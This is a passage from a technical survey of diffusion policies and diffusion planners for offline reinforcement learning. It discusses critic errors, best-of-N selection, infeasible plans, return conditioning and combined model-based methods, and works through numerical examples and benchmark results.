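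## How can a diffusion policy still choose bad actions?

A diffusion policy that copied the data perfectly would do no better than the behaviour policy. To do better, it needs a critic, which makes mistakes. It also copies the data imperfectly, especially in states that the data never covers. Gaussian policies have most of the same problems, but a few arise only because a diffusion policy builds each action in several steps.

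### Critic gradients that lead away from the data

In Diffusion-QL and similar methods, only the denoising loss keeps actions near the data, and it does so weakly. *DiffCPS* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this loss approximates, up to a constant, the divergence KL(β‖π), the average of log(β/π) over recorded actions. This divergence is large when the policy fails to generate recorded actions, but it hardly rises when the policy also generates actions that aren't in the data. In the steering example, recorded actions cluster around +0.8 and −0.8. If the policy moves 10% of its probability to the gap around 0 because the critic overestimates the value of actions there, KL(β‖π) rises from 0 to only 0.11. The reverse divergence KL(π‖β), which appears in the target policy's objective, rises to about 2.3. A Gaussian policy trained on log-likelihood plus a value term has the same weakness,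 because maximising log-likelihood minimises KL(β‖π).

A second problem affects only policies that denoise. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) points out that a critic estimates the value of actions the robot executes, while guidance acts on partly denoised ones. Diffusion Actor-Critic (DAC), a 2024 method, avoids sending gradients through the denoising chain by applying the critic directly to the noisy action. In the five-level schedule described earlier, noisy versions of the action 0.8 centre on 0.32 at level 3. No driver steered at 0.32, so the critic's slope there is extrapolated. If the critic wrongly has a peak at 0, that slope pulls the sample towards the gap.

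Selim and colleagues instead give a noisy action a_i the average value of the finished actions that could have produced it:

Q_noisy(s, a_i) = E[ Q(s,a) | a_i ]

Its gradient needs no derivative of the critic:

∇Q_noisy = E[ (Q(s,a) − Q_noisy(s, a_i)) · ∇ log p(a_i|a) ]

Here p(a_i|a) is the probability density of reaching a_i by adding noise to a. The slope of its logarithm points towards the position that a would have at that noise level. The gradient therefore pushes the sample towards finished actions with above-average values and away from the others. Suppose the sample is at 0 on level 3, and the critic values the right-hand cluster at 10 and the left-hand one at 9. The average is 9.5, and the gradient is about 0.19 to the right. It does not depend on the critic's value at 0. In practice the algorithm, NSAC, finishes the denoising chain four times from each noisy action and evaluates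 the critic on the four results.

This changes where training evaluates the critic but does not correct the critic's errors on finished actions. The guidance is also inexact because it uses a plain average of Q, the shortcut described earlier, which makes the guidance too strong when α is small.

NSAC scores higher than DAC on average in all three benchmarks. The averages are 95.7 and 92.9 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, 84.3 and 68.9 on four AntMaze datasets, and 67.9 and 64.0 on four OGBench tasks with camera images. On one of the OGBench tasks, NSAC's standard deviation is 14 points. Very strong guidance from the critic still lowered NSAC's scores, which Selim and colleagues attribute to the policy leaving the support of the data. The guidance strength they chose ranged from 1 to 100 across the locomotion datasets alone, so the method needs careful tuning.

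### Best-of-N selection and rare bad samples

Best-of-N selection avoids critic gradients and chooses only among actions that the behaviour model generates. But because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, it can select one of the model's rare bad actions if the critic overrates it. Suppose 5% of the model's samples are good actions, 1% are bad actions that the critic overrates, and the rest are mediocre. If the critic ranks the bad actions first and the good ones second, the outcome depends on N as follows:

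| Candidates N | A good action is among them | An overrated bad action is among them | The policy takes a good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 37% |
| 32 | 81% | 28% | 59% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 72% | 28% |

The last column peaks at about 35 candidates. Beyond that, extra candidates mostly add chances to pick a bad action. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a policy that takes a single sample makes about 10 bad choices and a best-of-32 policy makes about 275, so a robot that falls after one bad step would fail with either policy.

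The example assumes a worst-case critic. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, tested real critics by comparing the value of each recorded action with that of a uniformly random one. A critic trained with IQL rated the random action higher 43% of the time on Hopper's expert data, 33% on Walker2d's and 1.4% on HalfCheetah's. IDQL selects its actions with the same kind of critic, but uniformly random actions are usually further from the data than a diffusion model's stray samples, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often selection goes wrong.

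Selim and colleagues use a smaller N and a more cautious critic. NSAC draws ten candidates and trains ten critics, and it scores an action by the critics' average minus ρ times their standard deviation. Suppose the critics give a stray action an average of 12 with a standard deviation of 3, and a familiar action 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At ρ = 1 the scores are 9 and 9.5, so the familiar action ranks higher. This works only when the critics' estimates for the stray action differ. Selim and colleagues set ρ to 0 on 10 of their 19 datasets, which suggests that the penalty often did more harm than good.

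On balance, best-of-N selection seems to help on the locomotion tasks, where Diffusion-QL scored higher with 50 candidates than with one. It would be much riskier with a Gaussian policy. In the two-cluster example, 46% of the fitted Gaussian's samples fall in the gap, so ten candidates would almost always include at least one from the gap.

### Reweighting recorded actions with too few samples

Weighting or resampling actions by their value also avoids critic gradients, but it needs enough samples of good actions. He and colleagues tested two such methods on a task with two-dimensional actions scattered around a circle, where every recorded action earned a reward of 1. Weighted regression with a Gaussian policy moved its actions towards the centre of the circle, where there was no data. SfBC, which draws candidates from a diffusion model and resamples them by value, stayed on the circle,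 but with 15 denoising steps it produced a thin ring without the scatter in the data.

He and colleagues blame the sampling error from approximating the target policy with a limited number of candidates. The test does not isolate that cause, because small errors in the critic could also favour the middle of the ring. The Gaussian policy's failure was more serious, because it chose actions missing from the data, while SfBC chose actions that resembled recorded ones and only lost some variety.

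Their own method, DiffCPS, does not weight the training actions. It maximises Q subject to a cap on the divergence KL(β‖π), and since the denoising loss approximates that divergence, the cap is applied as a limit on the loss. The loss is scaled by a multiplier that rises when the loss exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. This is close to Diffusion-QL with a loss weight that adjusts itself during training. The user still has to choose the limit, and a limit on KL(β‖π) still allows a small share of actions in the gap, as the steering example showed. He and colleagues report that DiffCPS had the best average scores among the methods they compared on D4RL locomotion and AntMaze.

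### States missing from the data

In a state unlike any in the dataset, a diffusion policy has no example to imitate, and it can produce an action that looks like a recorded one but may belong to a different state. *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ada, Oztop and Ugur, 2024) demonstrates this with a task where both states and actions are points on a square. In two opposite quadrants of the state square, the expert acts near (0.8, 0.8) or (−0.8, −0.8). In the other two quadrants, it acts near (0.8, −0.8) or (−0.8, 0.8). All training states came from a small patch around the centre, covering 0.25% of the square. A cloned diffusion policy reproduced all four clusters of actions but ignored the state, so it often chose an action that was right for another quadrant. With a slightly larger patch, Gaussian and CVAE policies also failed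 to learn the pattern.

Ada and colleagues add a second output to the network that reconstructs the state from the same internal features that predict the noise, which discourages those features from discarding the state. After 20,000 training steps, the distance between generated and expert actions across the whole square was 1.62 for the plain diffusion policy and 0.39 with reconstruction. Setting the weight on reconstruction to zero gave 1.63, so the extra loss accounts for the improvement. With the smallest patch, the policy with reconstruction learned only one of the two correct clusters for each state.

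The task suits this repair because the rule that holds at the centre also holds at the edges. If the rule changes outside the data, reconstructing a state gives the policy no information about the right action. A harder test used a maze whose dataset had three regions removed, one of them around the goal. The repaired policy scored 35.0 and Diffusion-QL 13.1, but the standard deviations over five runs were 28.2 and 15.3, so the evidence for a real difference is weak. On the ordinary locomotion datasets, the repaired policy scored 89.6 and Diffusion-QL 89.3.

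### Errors that grow during denoising

A diffusion policy computes its action in several steps, whereas a Gaussian policy needs only one pass. Each step adds a small error, either because the noise prediction is wrong or because the steps are too coarse. In *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026) try to make these errors shrink. They treat denoising as a continuous path from noise to action and ask whether neighbouring paths converge or separate. An error of 0.1 at the start grows to 0.27 after one unit of time if the paths separate at a rate of 1, and shrinks to 0.037 if they converge at the same rate.

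Whether the denoising paths converge depends on how much the predicted noise changes when the noisy action changes slightly. The paths converge when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of these sensitivities is below a limit set by the noise schedule. Abyaneh and colleagues add a penalty on that eigenvalue to the denoising loss and estimate the eigenvalue with little compute, using three or four rounds of a standard approximation.

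A diffusion policy's sampling paths cannot converge everywhere if the policy is to keep two clusters of actions separate. Paths that start close together, but on opposite sides of the boundary between the clusters, must end far apart. A penalty that pushes paths together too strongly would merge the clusters, the averaging error that diffusion policies are meant to avoid. Abyaneh and colleagues aim for convergence within each cluster, and they name sensitivity to the penalty's weight as a key limitation.

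Their method averaged 65.7 over 14 D4RL datasets, compared with 61.2 for EDP, the diffusion method it extends. One dataset, a kitchen task with few demonstrations, accounted for about a quarter of the total gain, with its score rising from 32.9 to 51.0. The advantage grew when they trained on only 10% of the data, where they expected noise predictions to be worst. On a physical robot arm, the method solved three of four manipulation tasks, with 20 attempts at each. These comparisons hold only within the paper, because its baselines are weak. Its score for Diffusion-QL on Hopper's medium data was 36.6, compared with 79.9 when Dong and colleagues ran the original code and 90.5 in Selim and colleagues' table.

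### Staying close to poor data

A policy can avoid every error above and still act badly, because the recorded actions may themselves be poor. Any method that keeps a policy near the data has this problem. Dong and colleagues varied the weight on the value term of their diffusion policy from 1 to 5. On medium and medium-replay data, a higher weight raised the score by letting the policy move further from mediocre behaviour. On medium-expert data, a higher weight lowered the score because the policy moved away from good demonstrations. Their final weights ranged from 0.01 on kitchen tasks to 6.5 on AntMaze, and there is no direct way to tell from a dataset which weight will work best.

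They also try to make the critic reliable enough for the policy to move further safely. Their update adds a correction to the Bellman target:

Q(s,a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) + η( Q_β(s,a) − Q(s,a) )

Q_β is a second critic that estimates the behaviour policy's value, and η sets the strength of the correction. On two Walker2d datasets, the error in the learned values shrank as η rose from zero, then grew again when η was too large. Dong and colleagues use η = 0.35.

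This correction is stronger than it appears because it acts at every backup. Once the values settle, the critic discounts the policy's improvements over the behaviour policy by γ/(1+η) per step. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.35 that is 0.73, so improvements more than a few steps ahead hardly count. Suppose a single state repeats forever, and the behaviour policy earns 0.5 per step while the new policy earns 1. Their true values are 50 and 100. Q_β for the new policy's action is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, the value of taking that action once and then returning to the behaviour policy. The corrected critic therefore settles at (1 + 0.35 × 50.5) / (1 − 0.99 + 0.35), or about 51.9, for that action, and still ranks it first. However, it could rank a plan that loses reward now for a larger gain twenty steps later below the recorded behaviour.

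The theory does not cover these settings either. The convergence proof and error bounds require γ + η to be below 1, so at η = 0.35 they hold only for γ below 0.65, well short of the usual 0.99. In experiments, the method still averaged 87.4 on locomotion and 62.9 on AntMaze, compared with 84.4 and 57.1 for Diffusion-QL.

Some methods replace the denoising loss with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's actions from recorded ones, and train the policy to fool it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Diffusion Policies with Distribution-Matching Generator in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that fooling the discriminator conflicts with maximising return. Poor data makes the conflict worse because the best actions are then easy to tell from the recorded ones. Their method trains a diffusion policy as the generator to match a distribution, and adds a confidence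 measure from the discriminator to discourage unfamiliar actions. They report better D4RL results than earlier methods.

### Is an expressive policy necessary?

Several of these failures begin in the critic, so a better critic might make an elaborate policy unnecessary. Oh and Lee tested this idea with penalised action noise injection. They take a recorded action a, add noise to get a′, and train the critic at a′ towards the ordinary Bellman target minus a penalty:

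Q(s,a′) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − ‖a − a′‖²

The noise gives the critic training examples across the whole range of actions. In the steering example, noise sometimes changes +0.8 or −0.8 to 0, with targets of 10 − 0.64 and 9 − 0.64 respectively. The critic therefore learns a value of about 8.9 at 0, even if it would otherwise have extrapolated 15. A simple policy trained to maximize the critic's value can then settle on +0.8, since it has to represent only one good action, not both clusters.

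Too little noise leaves most of the action range untrained, while too much blurs the clusters together and can raise the values of actions far from the data. Oh and Lee reduce the risk by mixing many noise levels with some uniformly random actions. Low noise worked better on datasets with varied actions, and high noise worked better on expert datasets. Oh and Lee acknowledge that the level is still hard to choose without prior information about the dataset.

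On Hopper's expert data, the method cut the share of random actions that IQL's critic rated above the recorded one from 43% to 4%. Combined with TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm with a plain network as its policy, it averaged 90.2 on nine locomotion datasets, while five methods that use diffusion models scored between 75.6 and 88.7. On AntMaze it scored 77.7, just below the best of those five at 78.3. It added 3% to TD3's training time.

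The cleanest test would keep the critic fixed and change only the policy, from Gaussian to diffusion. Comparing IQL with IDQL comes close, because both train their critics the same way, although IDQL also adds best-of-N selection. The table compares the effect of switching from IQL to IDQL with the effect of adding noise injection to IQL, which changes the critic's training but keeps a simple policy. The first row uses scores listed by Selim and colleagues, and the second uses scores from Oh and Lee.

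| Change to IQL | Nine locomotion datasets | Four medium and large AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy with best-of-N selection (IDQL) | 77.0 → 82.1 | 57.1 → 75.1 |
| Noise injection in the critic's training | 77.0 → 87.2 | 49.1 → 63.0 |

On locomotion, improving the critic helped about twice as much as changing the policy. On AntMaze, changing the policy helped somewhat more than improving the critic, though the two papers start from different baselines there. The data may explain the difference. A single trained policy produced each medium locomotion dataset, so the recorded actions in a given state are probably similar and a Gaussian can fit them. The AntMaze data comes from a controller heading for many different destinations, so it can include actions in different directions from the same spot in the maze.

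When Oh and Lee added noise injection to QGPO, which guides a diffusion policy at every denoising step, its scores improved as well. So a policy that already stays close to the data can still benefit from a critic that is more accurate outside the data.

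## What changes when diffusion generates whole plans instead of single actions?

A diffusion policy generates one action and relies on a critic to evaluate its consequences. A diffusion planner generates a sequence of future states, with or without the actions between them. It can compare whole sequences, so it depends less on a critic, but the robot may be unable to follow a generated sequence.

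### Diffuser

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced Diffuser, the model on which most later planners build. It treats a stretch of a recorded trajectory as a table with one column per time step, and each column holds the state and action at that step. The model learns to remove noise from such tables, using the same noise-prediction loss as a diffusion policy. To choose an action, Diffuser works as follows:

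1. Fill a table with random noise.
2. Run one denoising step on the whole table.
3. Shift the result towards a higher return. A separate network J predicts the return of a noisy trajectory. The shift is ωΣ∇J, where ∇J is the slope of that prediction, Σ is the variance of the noise at this step and ω sets the strength of the guidance.
4. Overwrite the first state in the table with the robot's current state.
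5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, execute the first action, and plan again from the state that follows.

Image models use the method in step 4 to fill in missing parts of a picture. It works for any column, so a user can also fix the last state as a goal and let the model fill in the route. Janner and colleagues did this in Maze2D, where a ball has to roll to a goal. Diffuser averaged 119.5 and IQL 47.0. When the goal moved at the start of every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, and a version of IQL adapted to many goals scored 16.9. MPPI, a classical planner that samples many action sequences and favours those with high returns, averaged only 16.2 on the fixed goals, although it used the true simulator. So an accurate model is not enough when the only reward is hundreds of steps away. On the locomotion tasks, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about the same as CQL and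 IQL.

### Part dynamics model, part imitation

Errors compound quickly in a one-step dynamics model. If it makes an error of 0.01 at every step and the environment amplifies existing errors by 5% per step, the total error after 100 steps is about 26. Diffuser predicts all the columns together, so its estimate of the hundredth state isn't built on 99 earlier predictions, and its training loss penalises errors in late states as directly as errors in early ones. Diffuser still makes errors, but they may appear as neighbouring columns that don't fit together.

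In each denoising step, Diffuser's network updates each timestep of the plan using only the few timesteps around it. It learns what short stretches of a trajectory look like, and repeated steps make these stretches consistent with one another across the whole plan. This lets it join pieces of different trajectories. After training on straight paths only, it generated V-shaped paths by switching from one recorded path to another where they crossed.

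Whether such a model is a dynamics model depends on what one asks of it. If a single behaviour policy β collected the data, the probability of a recorded trajectory is

p(τ) = p(s₀) · Π β(a_t|s_t) · P(s_(t+1)|s_t, a_t)

where P is the environment's transition probability. A dynamics model learns P and a cloned policy learns β, but a planner learns the product. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Dynamics Models for Long-Horizon Rollout in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe trajectory models as a combination of dynamics model and policy, and set out to separate the two. Diffuser can predict how a typical logged drive continues. It has no reliable prediction for a car that takes the bend at 90 km/h, because no recorded trajectory includes that action. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside MPPI, the combination did no better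 than a random policy. They concluded that Diffuser's strength comes from joining modelling with planning, and not from more accurate prediction.

### Decision Diffuser

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, removed both the actions and the return network. Their model, Decision Diffuser, generates only states. A second, small network then recovers the action from two consecutive states:

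a_t = f(s_t, s_(t+1))

This network is an inverse dynamics model. It is trained by ordinary supervised learning, since every recorded transition contains both states and the action between them. Ajay and colleagues reasoned that joint torques change abruptly from step to step and are harder to generate than smooth sequences of states. They tested this on a robot arm pushing a block. When the arm took position commands, which are smooth, generating actions together with states succeeded 87.3% of the time and using inverse dynamics 87.8%. With torque commands, generating actions together with states succeeded 71.8% of the time and using inverse dynamics 84.7%.

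Decision Diffuser gets high returns by asking for them. During training, the noise-prediction network receives the return of each trajectory, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, except in a random quarter of cases, where the return is left blank. At test time the user requests a return of 1, and each denoising step uses

ε̂ = ε(no return) + ω · ( ε(return 1) − ε(no return) )

Decision Diffuser steers its plans toward high returns with classifier-free guidance, whose strength is set by a weight ω. At ω = 1, the guided prediction is the model's prediction for a return of 1. The experiments used values between 1.2 and 1.8, which exaggerate whatever distinguishes high-return trajectories from the rest. The method needs no critic, so no critic can overrate an unseen action. Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on locomotion, against 77.6 for CQL, and 61 on two robot-arm kitchen datasets, against 51.2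 for CQL.

Planning is slow, however. Choosing each action took 1.26 seconds because it required 100 denoising steps over the whole plan. Adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising that, instead of starting from scratch, cut the time to 0.21 seconds with minimal loss in performance.

### Plans that no action can carry out

These models don't force each planned state to be reachable from the one before. *DDAT* (2025) points out that there may be no actions that produce a generated sequence of states, and that Diffuser, which also generates the actions, learns to match them to the states only from examples. In a maze, a plan can therefore pass through a wall. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, found such plans, especially in the larger of two mazes, when they tested Diffuser between random starts and goals.

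Choosing among several plans by value makes this worse, because an impossible plan often looks best. Suppose the route through the corridors takes 60 steps and a straight line through the wall takes 20. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth 0.55 by the corridors and 0.82 through the wall. If 2% of sampled plans cross the wall, a batch of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a selector that considers only value will choose it. The inverse dynamics model must then predict the action that moves the robot from one side of the wall to the other. The out-of-distribution problem has therefore moved from actions to pairs of states, and Ajay and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse dynamics model can be wrong for pairs unlike those in the data.

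Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* that feasibility needs its own score. Their method, SAGE, trains a network on recorded data to predict the next state, in a learned compressed form, from the current state and action. At test time it measures how far the first few steps of each plan deviate from the network's predictions, discards the plans with the largest deviations, and picks the remaining plan with the highest value minus λ times the deviation. To test the measure, they shuffled the actions within a short window of a recorded trajectory, and the deviation rose sharply there. The formula resembles MOPO's reward penalty and has a similar weakness, because a step that is possible but rare in the data may also score badly.

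SAGE filters finished plans, while other methods correct them during denoising. In *Dynamics‑Aligned Diffusion Planning for Offline RL*, Wang, Jiang and Tan (2026) combine two gradients, one that raises the predicted return and one that makes the plan agree with a learned dynamics model. One version of their method uses a forward model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, to keep the planned states feasible. The other uses an inverse model to keep the actions executable. If a plan moves the ball from position 1.0 to 1.9 with an action that the forward model predicts would take it only to 1.3, the mismatch is 0.6. Reducing it pulls the planned position back or makes the push stronger. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on Maze2D and the locomotion tasks, and fewer mismatches between plans and dynamics.

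*Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) also guides every denoising step with learned reward and transition models. Balim, Li and Du (2025), in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, add a second diffusion model that has learned the dynamics to the planner's sampling process.

All these repairs depend on another network trained on the same data. That network should detect a plan that contradicts well-recorded physics, such as one in which the ball rolls through a wall where the data often show it stopping. But its prediction may also be wrong for transitions far from the data, and guidance could then push the plan towards that error, just as a policy can exploit the errors of a dynamics model.

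### Guidance that pulls a plan off the data

Return guidance can itself produce impossible plans. Diffuser's network J is trained to predict the average return of the clean trajectories that could lie behind a noisy one. Exact guidance instead requires the logarithm of the average of exp(return), as it does for single actions. Lee and Choi prove that the gap between Diffuser's guidance and exact guidance can be at least a constant times √d, where d is how many numbers the model generates. One Hopper action has 3 numbers, while a plan of 100 steps with 11 state values and 3 action values per step has 1,400. By this scaling, the bound is about 22 times larger for the plan. The proof shows that some noisy plans have such a gap, but not that typical ones do.

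Their fix, LoMAP, adds a projection after each guided step. It estimates the clean plan, finds the most similar recorded trajectories, adds the current level of noise to them, and computes the few directions that explain 99% of their variation. It then removes any part of the plan outside those directions. This requires no further network training. The table gives averages on D4RL. Hierarchical Diffuser first generates subgoals and then short plans between them.

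| Planner | Tasks | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | Maze2D | 119.5 | 136.3 |
| Diffuser | Locomotion | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| Diffuser | AntMaze, medium and large | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| Hierarchical Diffuser | AntMaze, medium and large | 55.3 | 86.7 |

The large gains on AntMaze suggest that bad subgoals caused much of the hierarchical planner's trouble. But the projection doesn't guarantee feasibility. If some of the similar trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average runs into the obstacle even though it lies within the allowed directions.

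An earlier repair, from *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023), scores a plan by how well it can be restored and uses the score to fix impossible steps. The paper's analysis of the score covers only Maze2D, where a plan through a wall is easy to recognise, and there is no such obvious check for a walking robot.

### Conditioning on luck

Asking a planner for a high return works only if good actions caused the high returns in the data. Suppose route A always returns 70, while route B returns 100 one time in five and 0 otherwise. Every recorded trajectory with a return of 100 took route B, so a planner asked for 100 chooses B, which earns 20 on average. A critic trained on the same data would learn the averages and favor A. Guidance by predicted return can make the same mistake, because making high-return trajectories more likely favors lucky transitions as well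 as good actions.

Ajay and colleagues tested this on the block-pushing task by replacing the policy's action with a random one a fraction p of the time. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| p | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 55.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| 0.10 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.15 | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 15.1 |

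With randomness added, Decision Diffuser loses its whole lead over Diffuser, and Ajay and colleagues blame return conditioning. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) presents the result as a limit on the benefit of inverse dynamics. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because Decision Diffuser differs from Diffuser in both return conditioning and inverse dynamics. Without randomness, a return-conditioned planner that also generates actions scored 71.8, no better than Diffuser, so inverse dynamics produced the lead that disappears. CQL, which does not condition on returns, also fell steeply, so part of the decline reflects a harder task.

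### Planning without Bellman updates

Diffuser and Decision Diffuser never apply the Bellman update, so they avoid the runaway overestimation that ruins naive offline training.

The drawback is that a planner learns what followed each state in the data, which may not be the best that could follow. Suppose one set of trajectories runs from A to B and stops, and another runs from B to the goal. The Bellman update carries the goal's value back through B to A, but a return predictor trained on the recorded totals gives no credit for the goal to a plan that follows the first kind of trajectory and ends at B. A planner can only solve this by generating the whole route in one plan. Ajay and colleagues showed that this can work by training Decision Diffuser on 500 trajectories from A to B and 500 from B to C, after which it produced nearly straight paths from A to C. But the route has to fit within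 the planning horizon, and Decision Diffuser averaged a score of 3.0 on AntMaze's medium and large mazes.

### Which design choices matter

These early scores could reflect weak designs more than a weakness of planning itself. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* by training and evaluating more than 6,000 diffusion models. They searched for the best overall configuration, which they named Diffusion Veteran, and then changed one component at a time.

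| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How to get good plans | Guidance by a return network, classifier-free guidance, or unguided sampling followed by selection with a critic | Selection did best overall, but classifier-free guidance was slightly ahead on the kitchen tasks |
| How to get actions | Generate them with the states, or use inverse dynamics | Inverse dynamics was much better on AntMaze and the kitchen tasks, about equal on Maze2D |
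| Spacing of planned states | Every step, or every m-th step | Skipping steps helped in almost all cases |
| Network | U-Net (convolutional) or Transformer | The Transformer won on 8 of 9 datasets |
| Depth of the Transformer | One layer or more | One layer was too few except in the smallest maze, and more layers did not always help |

The result for spacing fits the argument about Bellman updates, because a planner that cannot pass values back from beyond its horizon can benefit a lot from a longer one. A plan of 40 states covers 39 steps if it includes every step and 975 if it includes every 25th.

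Unguided selection works surprisingly well, given that most earlier planners relied on guidance. Lu and colleagues suggest that it works when the data contains many near-optimal trajectories, as in the mazes, because some unguided samples are then good. Guidance helped in the kitchen tasks, where most trajectories are suboptimal. Diffusion Veteran's critic learns from the recorded returns and only ranks finished plans, so its errors never enter a training target. The selected plan can still be infeasible, which is why SAGE uses Diffusion Veteran as its base planner.

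Diffusion Veteran averaged 83.2 on AntMaze, 163.6 on Maze2D and 83.8 on the kitchen tasks, where Diffuser had scored 13.3, 119.5 and 54.1. Diffusion planners can therefore do well on AntMaze without Bellman updates, despite Diffuser's low score. Diffusion Veteran clearly beat diffusion policies only on the kitchen tasks, where the best policy scored 66.6. On the other two benchmarks, a rerun of Diffusion-QL came close, with 80.5 on AntMaze and 159.8 on Maze2D. On locomotion, Diffusion-QL beat every planner, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the task, since running fast brings a reward at every step and needs little planning ahead.

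Changing one component at a time shows what matters near the best configuration, but the ranking could differ elsewhere. For example, guidance might perform better relative to selection in a planner built on a U-Net.

### Giving the planner a critic's preferences

Planning several steps apart makes the inverse dynamics model's job ambiguous. Many different first actions can lead to a state 25 steps away, and a model trained on the data chooses among them according to how often the behaviour policy did. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, correct this choice. They write the inverse dynamics model with Bayes' rule, where g is the planned state:

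p(a|s, g) ∝ P(g|s, a) · β(a|s)

P(g|s,a) is the probability that action a leads to g, and the behaviour policy β is a prior over actions. DPDP keeps P(g|s,a) but replaces β with π_Q, a diffusion policy trained with a critic, here using Diffusion-QL. In the example below, actions A and B can both reach g. π_Q gives action C the highest probability, but C rarely reaches g.

| Action | P(g given the action) | Prior β | Prior π_Q | Chosen with β | Chosen with π_Q |
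|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25% | 76% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 74% | 21% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2% | 3% |

The new prior switches the choice from B to A without abandoning the plan for C.

Nobody knows P(g|s,a), but Bayes' rule makes it proportional to p(a|s,g)/β(a|s), so the target becomes

p*(a|s, g) ∝ p(a|s, g) · π_Q(a|s) / β(a|s)

A single diffusion model supplies both p(a|s,g) and β(a|s), because training hides g from it part of the time. An and Zhou sample from the target in two ways. DPDP-inf adds the three models' noise predictions at each denoising step:

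ε̂ = ε_p + ( ε_Q − ε_β ) / b

At b = 1 this fully replaces the prior, and a larger b keeps more of the behaviour policy. The sum is not exactly the right prediction at intermediate noise levels, so the method adds a small corrective step after each denoising step. One corrective step helped on every group of tasks, but many lowered the scores on AntMaze. DPDP-ft instead retrains the inverse dynamics model to prefer actions sampled from π_Q over actions sampled from β, which needs extra training but runs faster.

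Dividing by β works only if π_Q and β cover roughly the same actions. An and Zhou assume they do because both are trained on the same data. But Diffusion-QL's denoising loss only weakly discourages actions missing from the data. For those actions, both learned terms in the ratio p(a|s,g)/β(a|s) are extrapolations, so the ratio may be high even if the action does not reach g.

An and Zhou retrained Diffusion-QL and Diffusion Veteran with matching noise schedules and compared them with the two combinations.

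| Tasks | Diffusion-QL | Diffusion Veteran | DPDP-inf | DPDP-ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 81.4 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D (3 datasets) | 158.2 | 159.5 | 168.9 | 167.4 |
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 88.8 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

DPDP-inf and DPDP-ft both beat the policy and the planner on the mazes. The gain is more convincing on Maze2D, because both improved on the planner in all three mazes. On AntMaze, about three quarters of DPDP-ft's improvement comes from one dataset, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8. DPDP-inf's average of 82.4 is also slightly below the 83.2 that Diffusion Veteran originally reported.

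A simpler alternative is best-of-N selection among actions sampled from the inverse dynamics model. It improved results on locomotion tasks but helped only modestly on Maze2D, where both versions of DPDP did better in every maze. As with a diffusion policy, selection tends to miss good actions that the model rarely generates.

On locomotion, DPDP-inf closes about a fifth of the 5.4-point gap between the planner and Diffusion-QL. Even fully replacing the prior adds at most one or two points per dataset. The rest of the gap probably comes from the planned states, which are still generated by a model of the recorded behaviour. Better actions can reach those states more efficiently, but they cannot make the planner generate a faster gait.

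## Do methods that combine a dynamics model with a generative model do better?

Some combined methods clearly do better, mainly when the generative model limits the actions whose outcomes the dynamics model has to predict. The methods below differ in which model proposes actions and which evaluates them.

### Predicting ten steps at once

MAC, the method that Park and colleagues propose in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, works with action chunks, which are short sequences of consecutive actions that the networks treat as one unit. Its dynamics model takes a state and the next n actions and predicts the state n steps later:

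s_(t+n) ≈ f(s_t, a_t, …, a_(t+n−1))

A second network predicts the total discounted reward over the chunk. Both networks learn by ordinary regression on segments of recorded trajectories. With n = 10, a rollout of 100 steps needs 10 model calls instead of 100.

Fewer calls help only if each call is accurate enough. In the earlier example of compounding error, the one-step model is off by about 26 after 100 steps but by only 0.126 after ten. A ten-step model is therefore more accurate only if its error per call is below 0.126.

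MAC trains as follows:

1. Train a flow policy to copy the recorded chunks.
2. Start from a recorded state, sample 8 chunks from the flow policy, and keep the one the critic rates highest.
3. Predict the reward for that chunk and the state at its end. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from there until the rollout has 10 chunks, or 100 steps.
4. At each chunk boundary, update the value V towards the predicted rewards up to the end of the rollout plus the discounted V of the last state.
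5. Update the critic for whole chunks, Q(s, chunk), towards the chunk's predicted reward plus the discounted V of the state it leads to.

MAC's discount factor is 0.999, so the value estimate at the end of a 100-step rollout still has a weight of 0.90. Long rollouts help here mainly because they need fewer backups. If each backup adds an error e to the value it passes back, the bias levels off at 999e with one-step updates and about 9.5e with 100-step updates.

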